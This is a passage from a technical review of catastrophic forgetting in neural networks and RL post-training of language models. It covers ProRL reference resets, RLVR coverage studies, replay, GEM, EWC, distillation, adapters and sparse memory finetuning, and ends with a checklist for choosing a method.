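Another possibility is that ordinary runs stop too early. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes ProRL, a 2025 method for long RLVR runs. Its premise is that as the model diverges from a fixed reference policy, the penalty for divergence grows until it dominates the objective and progress stalls. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and clears the optimizer's running averages.

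In the three-answer example, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives C a probability of 14%. If a reset makes that policy the new reference and training again reaches the optimum, the result is proportional to π₀e^(2r/β), which gives C 96%. One phase at β = 0.05 would have the same optimum. Resets let the model move away from the original in stages, but each one also removes some of the protection for the original model's behaviour.

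*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, over eight consecutive runs. The penalty was small (β = 0.0001), and a high sampling temperature kept the answers varied. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on a programming benchmark dropped sharply, but after a reset the validation scores continued to improve.

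Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to use the required answer tags, which the original model often ignored. The researchers also changed the training data, the rewards and the number of samples between runs, so the resets do not account for all of the improvement. The results show that long training can keep improving a model, but they are average scores rather than coverage at large k, so they do not show that the model can still solve every problem it could solve before.

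### Training on hard problems

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice of problems could explain the conflicting results. The paper uses "primacy bias" to mean a model's reliance on what it learned in pretraining, rather than on what it learned early in a reinforcement learning run.

In one experiment, a small network was pre-trained on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then fine-tuned with GRPO. Training mainly on the common digits reduced coverage. Training mainly on the rare ones increased it at first, but then the network forgot the common digits and coverage fell. When the network started from random weights, and so had no pretraining to forget, coverage did not shrink.

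They then trained language models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, without a reference penalty. They sorted the problems by how often a model solved them after an initial GRPO run and left out those it never solved. The table gives pass@128 on three benchmarks.

| Model and training problems (pass@128, %) | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, before training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
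| Qwen2.5, all problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5, easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5, hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.2, before training | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.2, all problems | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2, hard problems | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage better than training on the full set in all six comparisons. The evidence that it increased coverage beyond the original model's is much weaker. The Qwen model gained 1.1 points on OlympiadBench and the equivalent of one problem on MATH-500, while the Llama model stayed below its starting point on two of the three benchmarks. Each setting had only one training run.

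When they extended the hard-only Qwen run from 512 to 2,048 steps, pass@128 fell, although it kept rising on the problems the original model had never solved. The model was forgetting easier problems, and its average accuracy on MATH-500 declined. Some of the apparent gain on unsolved problems could come from selection, since the original model would probably solve a few of them if given another 128 attempts. But selection would not explain why the gain rose steadily from one checkpoint to the next, or why training on all the problems produced much smaller gains.

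### Does RLVR add abilities?

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR helps a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones. The ProRL paper suggests that longer training can expand what a model can solve, particularly on tasks where it starts out weak. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues argue that both can be right, because new solutions and forgotten ones offset each other in a single pass@k score. A model has fewer solved problems to lose on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle than on familiar mathematics, so its gains on the puzzle outweigh its losses. The results of Shen and colleagues partly fit this account. Pass@64 rose on logic and number puzzles but fell in mathematics and programming.

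Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then chose 20 problems near that limit, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's worked solutions, and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The result shows that a small amount of outside information can get past the sampling limit, but because the teacher supplied solutions that the models had not found themselves, it does not show that reinforcement learning could have found them alone. Yue and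 colleagues similarly found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had greater coverage than its base model.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible answer a tiny probability, so strictly speaking, almost no answer is new. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, it has only a 0.26% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in two, the model has gained an ability for anyone using it, even though the original model could have produced the same answer.

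A model cannot learn from a right answer it never samples. But because problems share weights, training on a related problem can make that answer more likely, just as training on one input of the two-weight model could improve its answer to another.

On balance, ordinary RLVR on mathematics often improves average accuracy but somewhat reduces coverage. The size of the reduction depends on the problems, the length of training and any outside help. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not show what happens in much larger runs.

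### When forgetting can help

Old knowledge is worth keeping only if the agent will need it again and could not easily relearn it. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes judging an agent by its average reward over a very long time, with a fixed limit on computation. The paper divides an agent's avoidable error into forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting measures the useful information about the future that the agent has lost and that later data does not supply again. Implasticity measures the useful information in new data that the agent fails to absorb. By this definition, losing information that will never be useful again does not add to the agent's error.

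One experiment tested the idea on images of digits, with the pixels and labels rearranged for each task. Every second task used the same rearrangement, while each of the others appeared only once. An agent that could store only 1,000 past examples soon forgot the tasks that appeared once, while one that could store a million remembered them. But the two agents had similar average accuracy.

In another comparison, one agent erased its network and its stored data after every task, so it had to relearn the recurring task each time. This hurt performance when tasks lasted 2,000 steps but made little difference when they lasted 20,000, because relearning then took up only a small part of the task. With very small networks, the agent that erased everything did better. A network with only ten units in each hidden layer lost plasticity when it was never reset, so it became less accurate over time.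 The experiment used only three random seeds, and its tasks were deliberately unrelated. Forgetting old tasks would have hurt performance more if they had helped with new ones.

Deleting stored episodes can also help. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards tested agents that had to find a reward in 20-by-20 grid mazes, using a table of the returns they had obtained from each position. In most mazes, agents did best when the table had room for only 60–70% of the positions, if nearby positions had similar codes. The agent could then use a neighbouring entry in place of a deleted one. This made its choices at neighbouring positions more consistent, and it took slightly shorter paths to the reward.

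The benefit depended on what the agent deleted. It normally overwrote the entry it had gone longest without updating, which tended to preserve positions near the reward and in narrow passages, where many routes meet. Deleting entries at random removed the benefit, and so did giving each position an unrelated code. Keeping only 25% of positions worsened performance in every maze except an open field.

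### Forgetting as a loss of self-consistency

In these examples, an agent loses something it does not need. Sanati and colleagues draw a different line, between losing information and changing a prediction for good reason. Their propensity to forget, introduced earlier, is the average shift in a learner's predictions when it trains on outcomes sampled from those predictions. If q stands for the learner's predictions about the future and q*ₖ for its average predictions after k such updates, a learner that forgets nothing is self-consistent:

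q = q*ₖ.

A coin shows how this works. Suppose a learner initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely and then sees three heads and one tail. Exact Bayesian updating gives a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss. If the learner now imagines that toss, its prediction rises to 5/7 after heads and falls to 4/7 after tails. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is

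(2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7) = 2/3,

exactly what it was before. Sanati and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that exact Bayesian learners never forget in this sense, even if their model of the world is wrong.

Suppose another learner stores its prediction as a single number, the log-odds of heads, and updates it by gradient descent. If it also starts at two-thirds, a step of size 1 moves its prediction to 73.6% after an imagined head and to 50.7% after an imagined tail. The weighted average is 66.0%, slightly below the original 66.7%, so the learner has forgotten a little without receiving any new evidence.

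A learner that forgets nothing by this definition can still fail an ordinary retention test. After 100 heads, the Bayesian learner gives heads a 99% chance. If someone then switches the coin and the next 100 tosses are tails, the predicted chance of heads falls to 50%. That prediction is much worse for the first coin, but the learner still counts as having forgotten nothing, because it has weighed all 200 tosses correctly under its assumption that there is only one coin. Engineers who need the old performance still have to measure it directly.

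Sanati and colleagues found that neural networks learned fastest when they had an intermediate propensity to forget. They varied the momentum and size of a network on a regression task and measured how quickly its training error fell. Networks that forgot very little adapted slowly, and those that forgot a great deal were unstable. But momentum and network size also affect learning in other ways, so the experiment does not show that forgetting itself caused the faster learning.

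### Exploration that depends on memory

In tasks with many steps, the search for better solutions often depends on retaining old ones, although the two have mostly competed in the discussion so far. Suppose a reward lies beyond a sequence of 20 moves that the agent has already learned. If the agent makes each move correctly 99% of the time, it completes the sequence in 82% of attempts. If its reliability drops to 95% per move, it completes the sequence in only 36% of attempts, so it has less than half as many chances to explore what comes next.

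Go-Explore, an algorithm that Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds on this dependence. It keeps an archive of the states it has reached and how it reached them. It repeatedly picks a promising state, returns there without exploring on the way, then tries new actions and adds any new states to the archive. Ecoffet and colleagues designed it partly to prevent what they call detachment, in which an agent leaves a promising area and forgets how to get back. Go-Explore scored far above earlier algorithms on Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which Fedus and colleagues found strong interference between rooms.

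Go-Explore's archive removes much of the conflict because it keeps old solutions available without requiring the current policy to favour them, so the policy is free to try something else. A reference penalty, by contrast, protects old behaviour by limiting what the current policy does. However, the simplest version of Go-Explore needs an environment that can restart from a saved state, which is possible in most simulators but not with most physical robots.

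Instability can also help an agent explore. Schaul and colleagues hypothesise that policy churn is a useful form of exploration, and that the random actions researchers usually add matter less than expected. At the rate of churn they measured, a standard agent would change its choice of action in about nine of 100 typical states after one update, whereas an agent that acts at random 1% of the time would take a random action in about one of them. If churn does help exploration, a method that suppresses every policy change could reduce forgetting but leave the agent with too little variety in its behaviour.

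### When the two aims conflict and when they support each other

Keeping old solutions and searching for better ones conflict most directly when a penalty keeps the policy close to answers that are common but inferior, as in the example with β = 0.5. They also conflict when problems share weights and their gradients point in opposing directions, or when the agent has too little capacity for both old and new knowledge. Keeping old solutions helps the search when an old skill gets the agent to where it needs to explore, or when what it learned on one problem makes the solution to another more likely.

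Which old knowledge an agent keeps also matters. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni et al., 2025) studies agents that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue by trial and error. They start fine-tuning with two sources of knowledge, the pre-trained policy and the dataset. The paper predicts that fine-tuning works best when it preserves whichever has the higher average return.

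They tested this in 63 settings, which combined simulated walking, navigation and manipulation tasks with three pretraining methods. The prediction was correct in 45 settings, and the result was the opposite of the prediction in three. When the policy was clearly better than the data, methods that preserved the policy did better in 24 of 32 settings. When the data were better, methods that kept training on them did better in 19 of 23, even though some of these methods discarded the pretrained weights. When the two were about equally good, the prediction was that it would make no difference which one was preserved, and this was correct in only two of eight settings.

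## Limiting forgetting across a sequence of supervised tasks

How to limit forgetting depends on what is available when a new task arrives. If some of the old data has been kept, the model can train on it again. If only the trained network has been kept, a penalty can hold its weights or outputs near their old values. If there is room for more parameters, the new task can use its own while the old ones stay unchanged.

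### Old data: replay

Replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data for the new one. In the notation of van de Ven and colleagues, training minimises

total loss = loss on current data + loss on replayed data,

sometimes with a weight on the second term. In the two-weight example, where the model first learned to answer 1 to the input (1,0) and then had to answer 0 to (1,1), one stored copy of the first example is enough. The total loss then has a single minimum at (1, −1), where both answers are right.

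Replay requires extra storage and computation. Adding one old example to a batch for every new one roughly doubles the time it takes to process. But replay doesn't have to repeat all the earlier training, because keeping a skill usually takes less data than learning it. Replaying examples that the new task doesn't disturb also does little good, so some methods look for stored examples that resemble the new data.

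The buffer needs a rule for which examples to keep. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide the space equally among the tasks and keep the last examples of each, which is reasonable only if the data within a task arrive in random order. If the number of tasks is unknown, each task's share has to shrink as new tasks arrive. If there are no task boundaries, reservoir sampling works. Once a buffer with M places is full, the nth example replaces a random stored example with probability M/n, so every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer.

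The number of stored examples can make a large difference to accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks of five image classes each, using their own method, which also relies on stored examples. Final accuracy was 48.7% with 200 stored images in total, 57.9% with 1,280, and 65.4% with 5,120, which is about a tenth of the training data.

A network can memorise a small buffer, so that its loss on the stored examples stays near zero while its accuracy on other examples from the same task falls. Storing examples is also impossible if the law or a contract requires the data to be deleted. An alternative is to train a second network to generate examples like the old ones, but that network also has to learn continually, and it struggles with complex images.

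### Old data: constraining the gradient

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, uses the stored examples as a constraint. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new data and gₖ the gradient of the loss on the stored examples of task k. A small step along −g changes the loss on task k by approximately

−η (g · gₖ),

where η is the step size. A negative dot product therefore means that the step would make task k worse. GEM replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that satisfies g̃ · gₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier task. Finding it means solving a small optimisation problem with one variable per earlier task, and the method needs a separate gradient for each of those tasks at every step.

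Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, cut this cost by using one constraint for all the earlier tasks together. They draw a random batch from the whole memory and compute its gradient, g_ref. If g · g_ref is negative, the update uses

g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref)/(g_ref · g_ref)] g_ref,

which removes the part of g that points against g_ref. Otherwise g stays as it is. A-GEM was about 100 times faster than GEM and needed about a tenth of the memory, with similar average accuracy.

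In the two-weight model, the projection prevents further forgetting but doesn't undo the forgetting caused by the first step. At (1, 0) the model fits the old example perfectly, so that example's gradient is zero and the constraint allows any step. A first step of size 0.1 on the new example moves the weights to (0.9, −0.1). The old answer is now 0.9 instead of 1, which gives g_ref = (−0.1, 0), while g = (0.8, 0.8). The projection changes g to (0, 0.8), so from here on only the second weight moves, and training ends at (0.9, −0.9). The new answer is then correct, but the old one stays at 0.9, whereas replay would have brought it back to 1.

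A-GEM can also make one old task worse while improving another. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (3,0) and (−1,0), and the new gradient is (1,0). The average of the old gradients is (1,0), so A-GEM accepts the step even though it raises the loss on the second old task. GEM would block it. Consistent with this, Chaudhry and colleagues found that GEM had less worst-case forgetting and A-GEM had better average accuracy.

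### Old weights: elastic weight consolidation

If the old data are gone, a record of which weights mattered for the old tasks can partly replace them. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) presents elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which uses Bayes' rule to derive such a record.

Let θ stand for all the weights, and D_A and D_B for the data of the old and new tasks. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, then

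log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant.

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task. The second is the posterior from the old task, which contains everything the old data imply about the weights. Adel (2025) explains in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* that the posterior after one task serves as the prior for the next, so in principle the old data are no longer needed.

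Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a deep network. EWC approximates it near its peak θ*, the weights at the end of the old task. The slope is zero at the peak, so the first term that varies is quadratic:

log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move in each direction. Two more approximations make it affordable. The Fisher information matrix F, which needs only first derivatives, replaces H. EWC then keeps only the diagonal of F, with one number per weight. The result is

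loss = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_B is the loss on the new task and Fᵢ is the average of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂θᵢ)² over old inputs x and over answers y drawn from the model itself. If L_B and F are both averages over examples, the derivation sets λ to the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. In practice, experimenters tune it.

For the two-weight model with squared error, F is the average of xxᵀ over the old inputs. The only old input is (1,0), so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, and EWC penalises only the first weight.

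| Penalty while learning the second input | Final weights | Answer to (1,0), target 1 | Answer to (1,1), target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| First weight only (EWC) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Both weights equally, strength 1 | (2/3, −1/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

EWC forgets nothing here, for any positive λ. The old loss in this model is exactly quadratic, so the penalty is identical to the loss on a stored copy of the old example. Penalizing all weights equally gets both answers wrong, because it also restricts the second weight, which was free to change.

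Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a real network trained on permuted MNIST, a benchmark in which each task is to classify handwritten digits whose pixels have been shuffled into a different fixed order. With an equal penalty on all weights, the network retained the first task fairly well but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second task and retained the first.

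EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, the weight's old value and importance, and needs a pass over the old data before that data becomes unavailable. It assumes that a good solution for both tasks lies near θ*, which is more likely in a large network, and that the quadratic approximation still holds after the weights have moved. It also tends to need long training. Chaudhry and colleagues found it only slightly better than no protection when training made a single pass through each task's data.

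In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared several versions of the calculation found in published code. Popular libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, so two examples with gradients of +1 and −1 cancel out and the weight looks unimportant. On five tasks of two image classes each, with the task known at test time, accuracy was 69.5% without a penalty, 83.4% with the batched version and 84.9% with the exact calculation. Using the exact calculation on only 500 old examples gave 84.6% and took no longer than the batched version. The differences between the versions are less than two standard errors. The better reason to avoid batching is that it changes the best λ by orders of magnitude, so a λ copied from another paper may be useless.

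The Fisher information also shrinks when a task is easy. For a choice between two classes, its value with respect to the output score is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one of them. This value is 0.09 at 90% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) gives this shrinkage as the reason EWC needed extreme values of λ on pairs of handwritten digits.

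### When the diagonal is not enough

Reversing the order of the two examples breaks EWC. Suppose the model starts at (0,0), which already gives the right answer of 0 to (1,1), and then has to learn to answer 1 to (1,0). The solution to both is still (1, −1). For the old input (1,1), the full Fisher matrix has a 1 in all four places, and its penalty is

(λ/2)(w₁ + w₂)²,

which is zero at (1, −1). The matrix records that a rise in one weight does no harm if the other falls by the same amount. The diagonal leaves this out, and its penalty is

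(λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

Nothing now pushes the second weight away from zero. The first weight ends at 1/(1 + λ), which is also the model's answer to both inputs. With λ = 1, the model answers 0.5 to each, when the correct answers are 1 and 0. Increasing λ reduces the error on the old task but raises the error on the new one, and the two errors always add up to 1.

In bigger networks the gap can be much wider. *Layers Matter* (2026) proves that the largest curvature of a matrix can be up to as many times the average of its diagonal as there are weights. The ratio is 2 in the example, and could in theory reach 1,000 for a block of 1,000 weights. It is greatest when the curvature is concentrated in one direction, and the paper argues that this is nearly the case in trained networks.

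Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, replaced the diagonal approximation with one that keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer. Their network stayed above 90% accuracy across 50 permuted MNIST tasks, well above related methods at the time.

Weight penalties still fail in class-incremental learning when they use a better matrix. De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*. Suppose a network that knows the digits 0 and 1 sees a picture of a 2 and gives it a 20% probability of being a 0. Training raises the score for 2 and lowers the score for 0, and the data contains no pictures of 0 to raise it again. The size of these changes varies from picture to picture, but the gradient of a weight penalty depends only on the weights,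 so it can offset the average change but not the individual ones. De Haan and colleagues propose a network in which the penalty acts on the activity of units while each example is being processed, and report that it outperforms ordinary penalties without replay.

### Old weights: distillation

A penalty on weights is an indirect way to protect what a network does, since a tiny change to many weights can alter the output a lot. Distillation penalises changes in the output itself. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed a version that needs no old data:

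1. Run the old network on every new training image and record its probabilities for the old classes.
2. Add output units for the new classes and train only those, with all other weights frozen.
3. Train the whole network on the new labels, with an added loss that keeps its old-class probabilities close to the recorded ones.

The added loss is

−Σᵢ yᵢ′ log ŷᵢ′,

where y′ are the recorded probabilities and ŷ′ the current ones, after taking the square root of each and rescaling them to add up to 1. This gives small probabilities more influence. For example, 90%, 9% and 1% become 70%, 22% and 7%. Li and Hoiem found that other reasonable losses worked nearly as well.

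The method is only slightly slower than ordinary fine-tuning. Its main assumption is that the new images can reveal how the network behaves on the old task. The table shows results when this is roughly true and when it isn't. The network is AlexNet, an early image classifier, first trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet.

| Accuracy, % | ImageNet, after indoor scenes | Indoor scenes | ImageNet, after digits | Digits |
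|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights frozen, new classifier on top | 57.1 | 61.2 | 57.1 | 98.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 53.9 | 63.7 | 47.0 | 99.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 55.9 | 64.5 | 49.8 | 99.3 |
| Joint training with the old data | 56.4 | 63.9 | 57.0 | 99.3 |

With photographs of rooms as the new task, distillation recovered most of the old-task accuracy that fine-tuning lost, and it did slightly better than fine-tuning on the new task. With handwritten digits, the old network's predictions of which animal or vehicle a digit resembled gave little information about how it behaved on photographs, and ImageNet accuracy fell by more than seven points. Joint training lost almost no accuracy in that case, so one network could do both tasks well.

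Step 2 is worth copying even without distillation. When Li and Hoiem fine-tuned the network on bird species without first training the new output units, ImageNet accuracy fell to 42.5%, versus 50.9% with that step. Random output units probably send large, meaningless gradients into the rest of the network. However, the step lowered accuracy on the bird task by about three points.

Errors build up over a long sequence of tasks, because the outputs recorded for each new task come from a network that has already drifted. Li and Hoiem found that their method fell behind joint training on the older tasks as they added new ones.

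### Room for more parameters

The surest way to preserve a network's behaviour on old tasks is to freeze the weights it uses for them. Progressive networks, introduced by Andrei Rusu and colleagues in 2016, add a new network (a "column") for each task and freeze the earlier ones, so performance on old tasks can't deteriorate. Each new column also receives the hidden activations of the old columns as input, so it can reuse what they learned.

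But progressive networks grow quickly. If the connections between each pair of columns have as many weights as a layer within a column, 20 tasks need 210 blocks of weights that size, while 20 unconnected networks would need 20. In the comparison by Chaudhry and colleagues, progressive networks had the best accuracy on permuted MNIST, where each task had plenty of data. They learned poorly when tasks had few examples, and ran out of memory on 20-task sequences of bird and animal pictures.

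PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik proposed in 2018, fits several tasks into a network of fixed size. After training on a task, it removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, briefly retrains the rest and then freezes them. The next task can use the frozen weights but trains only the freed ones. A stored mask shows which weights each task uses. The network has fewer free weights after each task. If each task keeps half of the weights still free, the fifth keeps about 3% of the network.

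Both methods need the task's identity to select the right column or mask. If the system has to infer the task, inferring the wrong one leads to a wrong answer. Freezing weights therefore shifts the difficulty of class-incremental learning to identifying the task.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) apply the same idea to large pre-trained models. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

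W′ = W + BA.

If W has 2,048 rows and columns, B is 2,048 by r and A is r by 2,048, where r is the rank. With r = 32, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4.2 million in W. One can keep a separate adapter for each task and load it when needed. Removing all adapters restores the original model exactly, but that guarantee no longer applies once an adapter is switched on for every input or added permanently to W.

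### One comparison under equal conditions

Van de Ven and colleagues also tested the other approaches in the experiments on split image datasets introduced earlier for EWC and replay. Methods with a buffer could keep 100 examples per class. The last three columns are for Split CIFAR-100.

| Final accuracy, % | Split MNIST, class-incremental | CIFAR-100, task-incremental | CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
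|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| A-GEM | 65.1 | 73.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Replay of stored examples | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Replay of generated images | 90.4 | 71.4 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Generative classifier | 93.8 | – | – | 46.8 |
| Separate networks | – | 76.8 | – | – |
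| Joint training | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

When the task is known, EWC and distillation store no data and do about as well as replay. In class-incremental learning, EWC fails on CIFAR-100 as it did on Split MNIST. Distillation does better on CIFAR-100, possibly because its tasks all consist of similar photographs, but still falls 12 points short of replay.

Plain replay outperformed A-GEM in every comparison when both used the same stored examples, although A-GEM requires more computation. Chaudhry and colleagues had found that A-GEM performed best among the methods they tested in single-pass training, but plain replay was not among the baselines they describe. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) had already reported that simple replay matched more elaborate methods when given the same amount of memory.

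Apart from joint training, the generative classifier has the highest class-incremental scores in the table. On Split MNIST, a method not shown there, which replays generated internal features instead of images, scored slightly higher, at 94.4%. The generative classifier trains a separate generative model for each class and picks the class whose model fits the image best. Because the models are trained separately, learning a new class can't lower an old class's score. The method needs up to three times as many parameters.

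Two details of the CIFAR-100 set-up favour some methods. A buffer of 100 examples per class holds a fifth of the training data, compared with less than 2% on MNIST. The researchers also trained the early layers of every network on similar images and then froze them, so forgetting could only happen in the later layers.

### Large pre-trained models

The original training data of a large language model are often private or too big to reuse in full, but reusing a small sample can greatly reduce forgetting. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued pretraining models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters on a new English dataset, drawing 5% of the training data from the old one. With a suitable learning rate schedule, these models matched models trained from scratch on both datasets. When switching from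 English to German, which they tested only on the smaller model, they used 25% old data.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay becomes more burdensome as a model accumulates experience, especially since modern models go through several rounds of training with different kinds of data. They instead changed as few weights as possible.

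Their model had 1.3 billion parameters, and one of its 22 layers contained a memory of a million slots. Each word the model processes reads only a few dozen slots per lookup, but some slots serve many purposes, so training every slot that a fact touches still causes severe forgetting. The method therefore ranks each slot by

(its share of all reads in this batch) × log[(|B| + 1)/(n + 1)],

where |B| is the number of background batches of general text and n is how many of them read the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that 999 of them read gets a factor of 0.001, and a slot that nine of them read gets 4.6. Only the top-ranked slots are trained, 500 at a time in the main experiment.

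Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general knowledge questions it had not trained on.

| Method, 1.3-billion-parameter model | Fall in NaturalQuestions score, relative to its starting value |
|---|---|
| Training all weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory updates | 11% |

A LoRA adapter with few parameters can still change the output for every input, and here it was active during the test. Sparse updates did well because they avoided the slots that other knowledge relied on. When Lin and colleagues chose the same number of slots only by how often the batch read them, ignoring the background text, the model learned as much but forgot more.

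One weakness of the comparison is that the sparse method used a different optimizer from the other two, although it still forgot less when all three used the same one. Training on paraphrases of a single fact at a time is also an unusually harsh test for ordinary fine-tuning. With longer and more varied documents, full training and LoRA learned as much as the sparse method but still forgot more. None of the three methods had old data to replay.

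Lin and colleagues built the memory into the model before pretraining, which most users can't do. Two later studies added memory layers to existing models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports little forgetting with sparse updates, while full fine-tuning badly damaged performance on school mathematics problems. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and a four-option multiple-choice medical exam. Sparse updates raised the model's exam score by 2.5 points and changed two measures of general ability by about one point or less. LoRA and full fine-tuning caused more forgetting but also raised the exam score more. Some of the advantage of sparse updates may therefore come from learning less, and a fair comparison would stop each method at the same exam score.

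Model merging takes place after training. The simplest form averages the old and new weights:

θ_merged = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new.

Merging needs both copies of the model but no data, except to choose α. In the two-weight example, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) is (0.75, −0.25), which gives outputs of 0.75 and 0.5 on the two tasks. In a linear model, merging can only trade one error for the other, and it never reaches (1, −1). Merging can work better in deep networks. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2021 that averaging an image model with its fine-tuned version could keep high accuracy on the new task and recover much of the original's robustness to unfamiliar kinds of picture. This works only if the loss stays low on the path between the two sets of weights, which is less likely the further training has moved them apart.

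The choice of new training data also affects forgetting, particularly whether the model generated the answers itself.

### What to try first

It makes sense to start with the cheapest method that fits the data and the way the system will be used.

1. Train once in sequence with no protection and, if the data allow it, once on everything together. The gap between the two is the most that any of these methods can normally recover. Training new output units first and lowering the learning rate may close part of it, but the new task's score has to hold up too.
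2. If old data are available, use replay. Test the model on old examples that were never in the buffer. If it does well on the buffer and badly on the others, it has memorised the buffer, which then needs to be larger or more varied.
3. If the task is always known in use, give each task its own adapter or small network. With the adapter off, the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs should match the original's exactly. If a program chooses the adapter, measure how often it chooses wrongly.
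4. If only the old model is left and the new inputs resemble the old ones, use distillation. The distillation loss can be low on the new inputs while behaviour on the old ones has changed, so at least a few dozen old examples are needed as a test.
5. If the inputs differ but someone computed the weights' importance before deleting the data, try EWC in task- or domain-incremental problems. It should beat an equal penalty on all weights after both have been tuned. If it doesn't, the importance estimates are adding nothing.
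6. If training has already finished and the old model still exists, try merging. Plot the old and new scores for several values of α. A useful merge lies above the straight line between the two original models.

Gradient projection is mainly worth trying when the model can see each new example only once. How often the constraint changes a training step is worth tracking, because if it rarely does so while scores on old tasks fall, the stored examples don't represent those tasks. Sparse updates are promising for adding facts to a language model, but the evidence so far comes from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. A comparison with LoRA should match the two methods' scores on the new material and preferably include some replay in both.

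## Limiting forgetting within one reinforcement learning run

Replay, penalties on change and frozen copies of a network also limit forgetting within a single reinforcement learning run. Standard algorithms have long used all three, mainly to keep training stable. The agent can usually practise an old skill again, because its environment or prompts are still available. But it has to do so before the skill decays so far that the agent no longer makes any good attempts to learn from.

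### The replay buffer and target network of DQN

DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced for Atari games, estimates the value of each action. It keeps the latest million steps of play in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of 32. An agent that has moved on to the second room of a game therefore keeps training on its steps from the first room until newer steps replace them in the buffer.

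DQN makes one update on a batch of 32 stored steps for every four steps of play, so it trains on each stored step about eight times before overwriting it. A larger buffer spreads those eight uses over a longer period without changing their number. This protects old skills for longer, but the agent learns more slowly from new discoveries and may take a long time to repeat a much better route after finding it. It also trains more on the behaviour of outdated policies. If the buffer is too small, the agent's play from saved early states gets worse soon after it stops visiting them.

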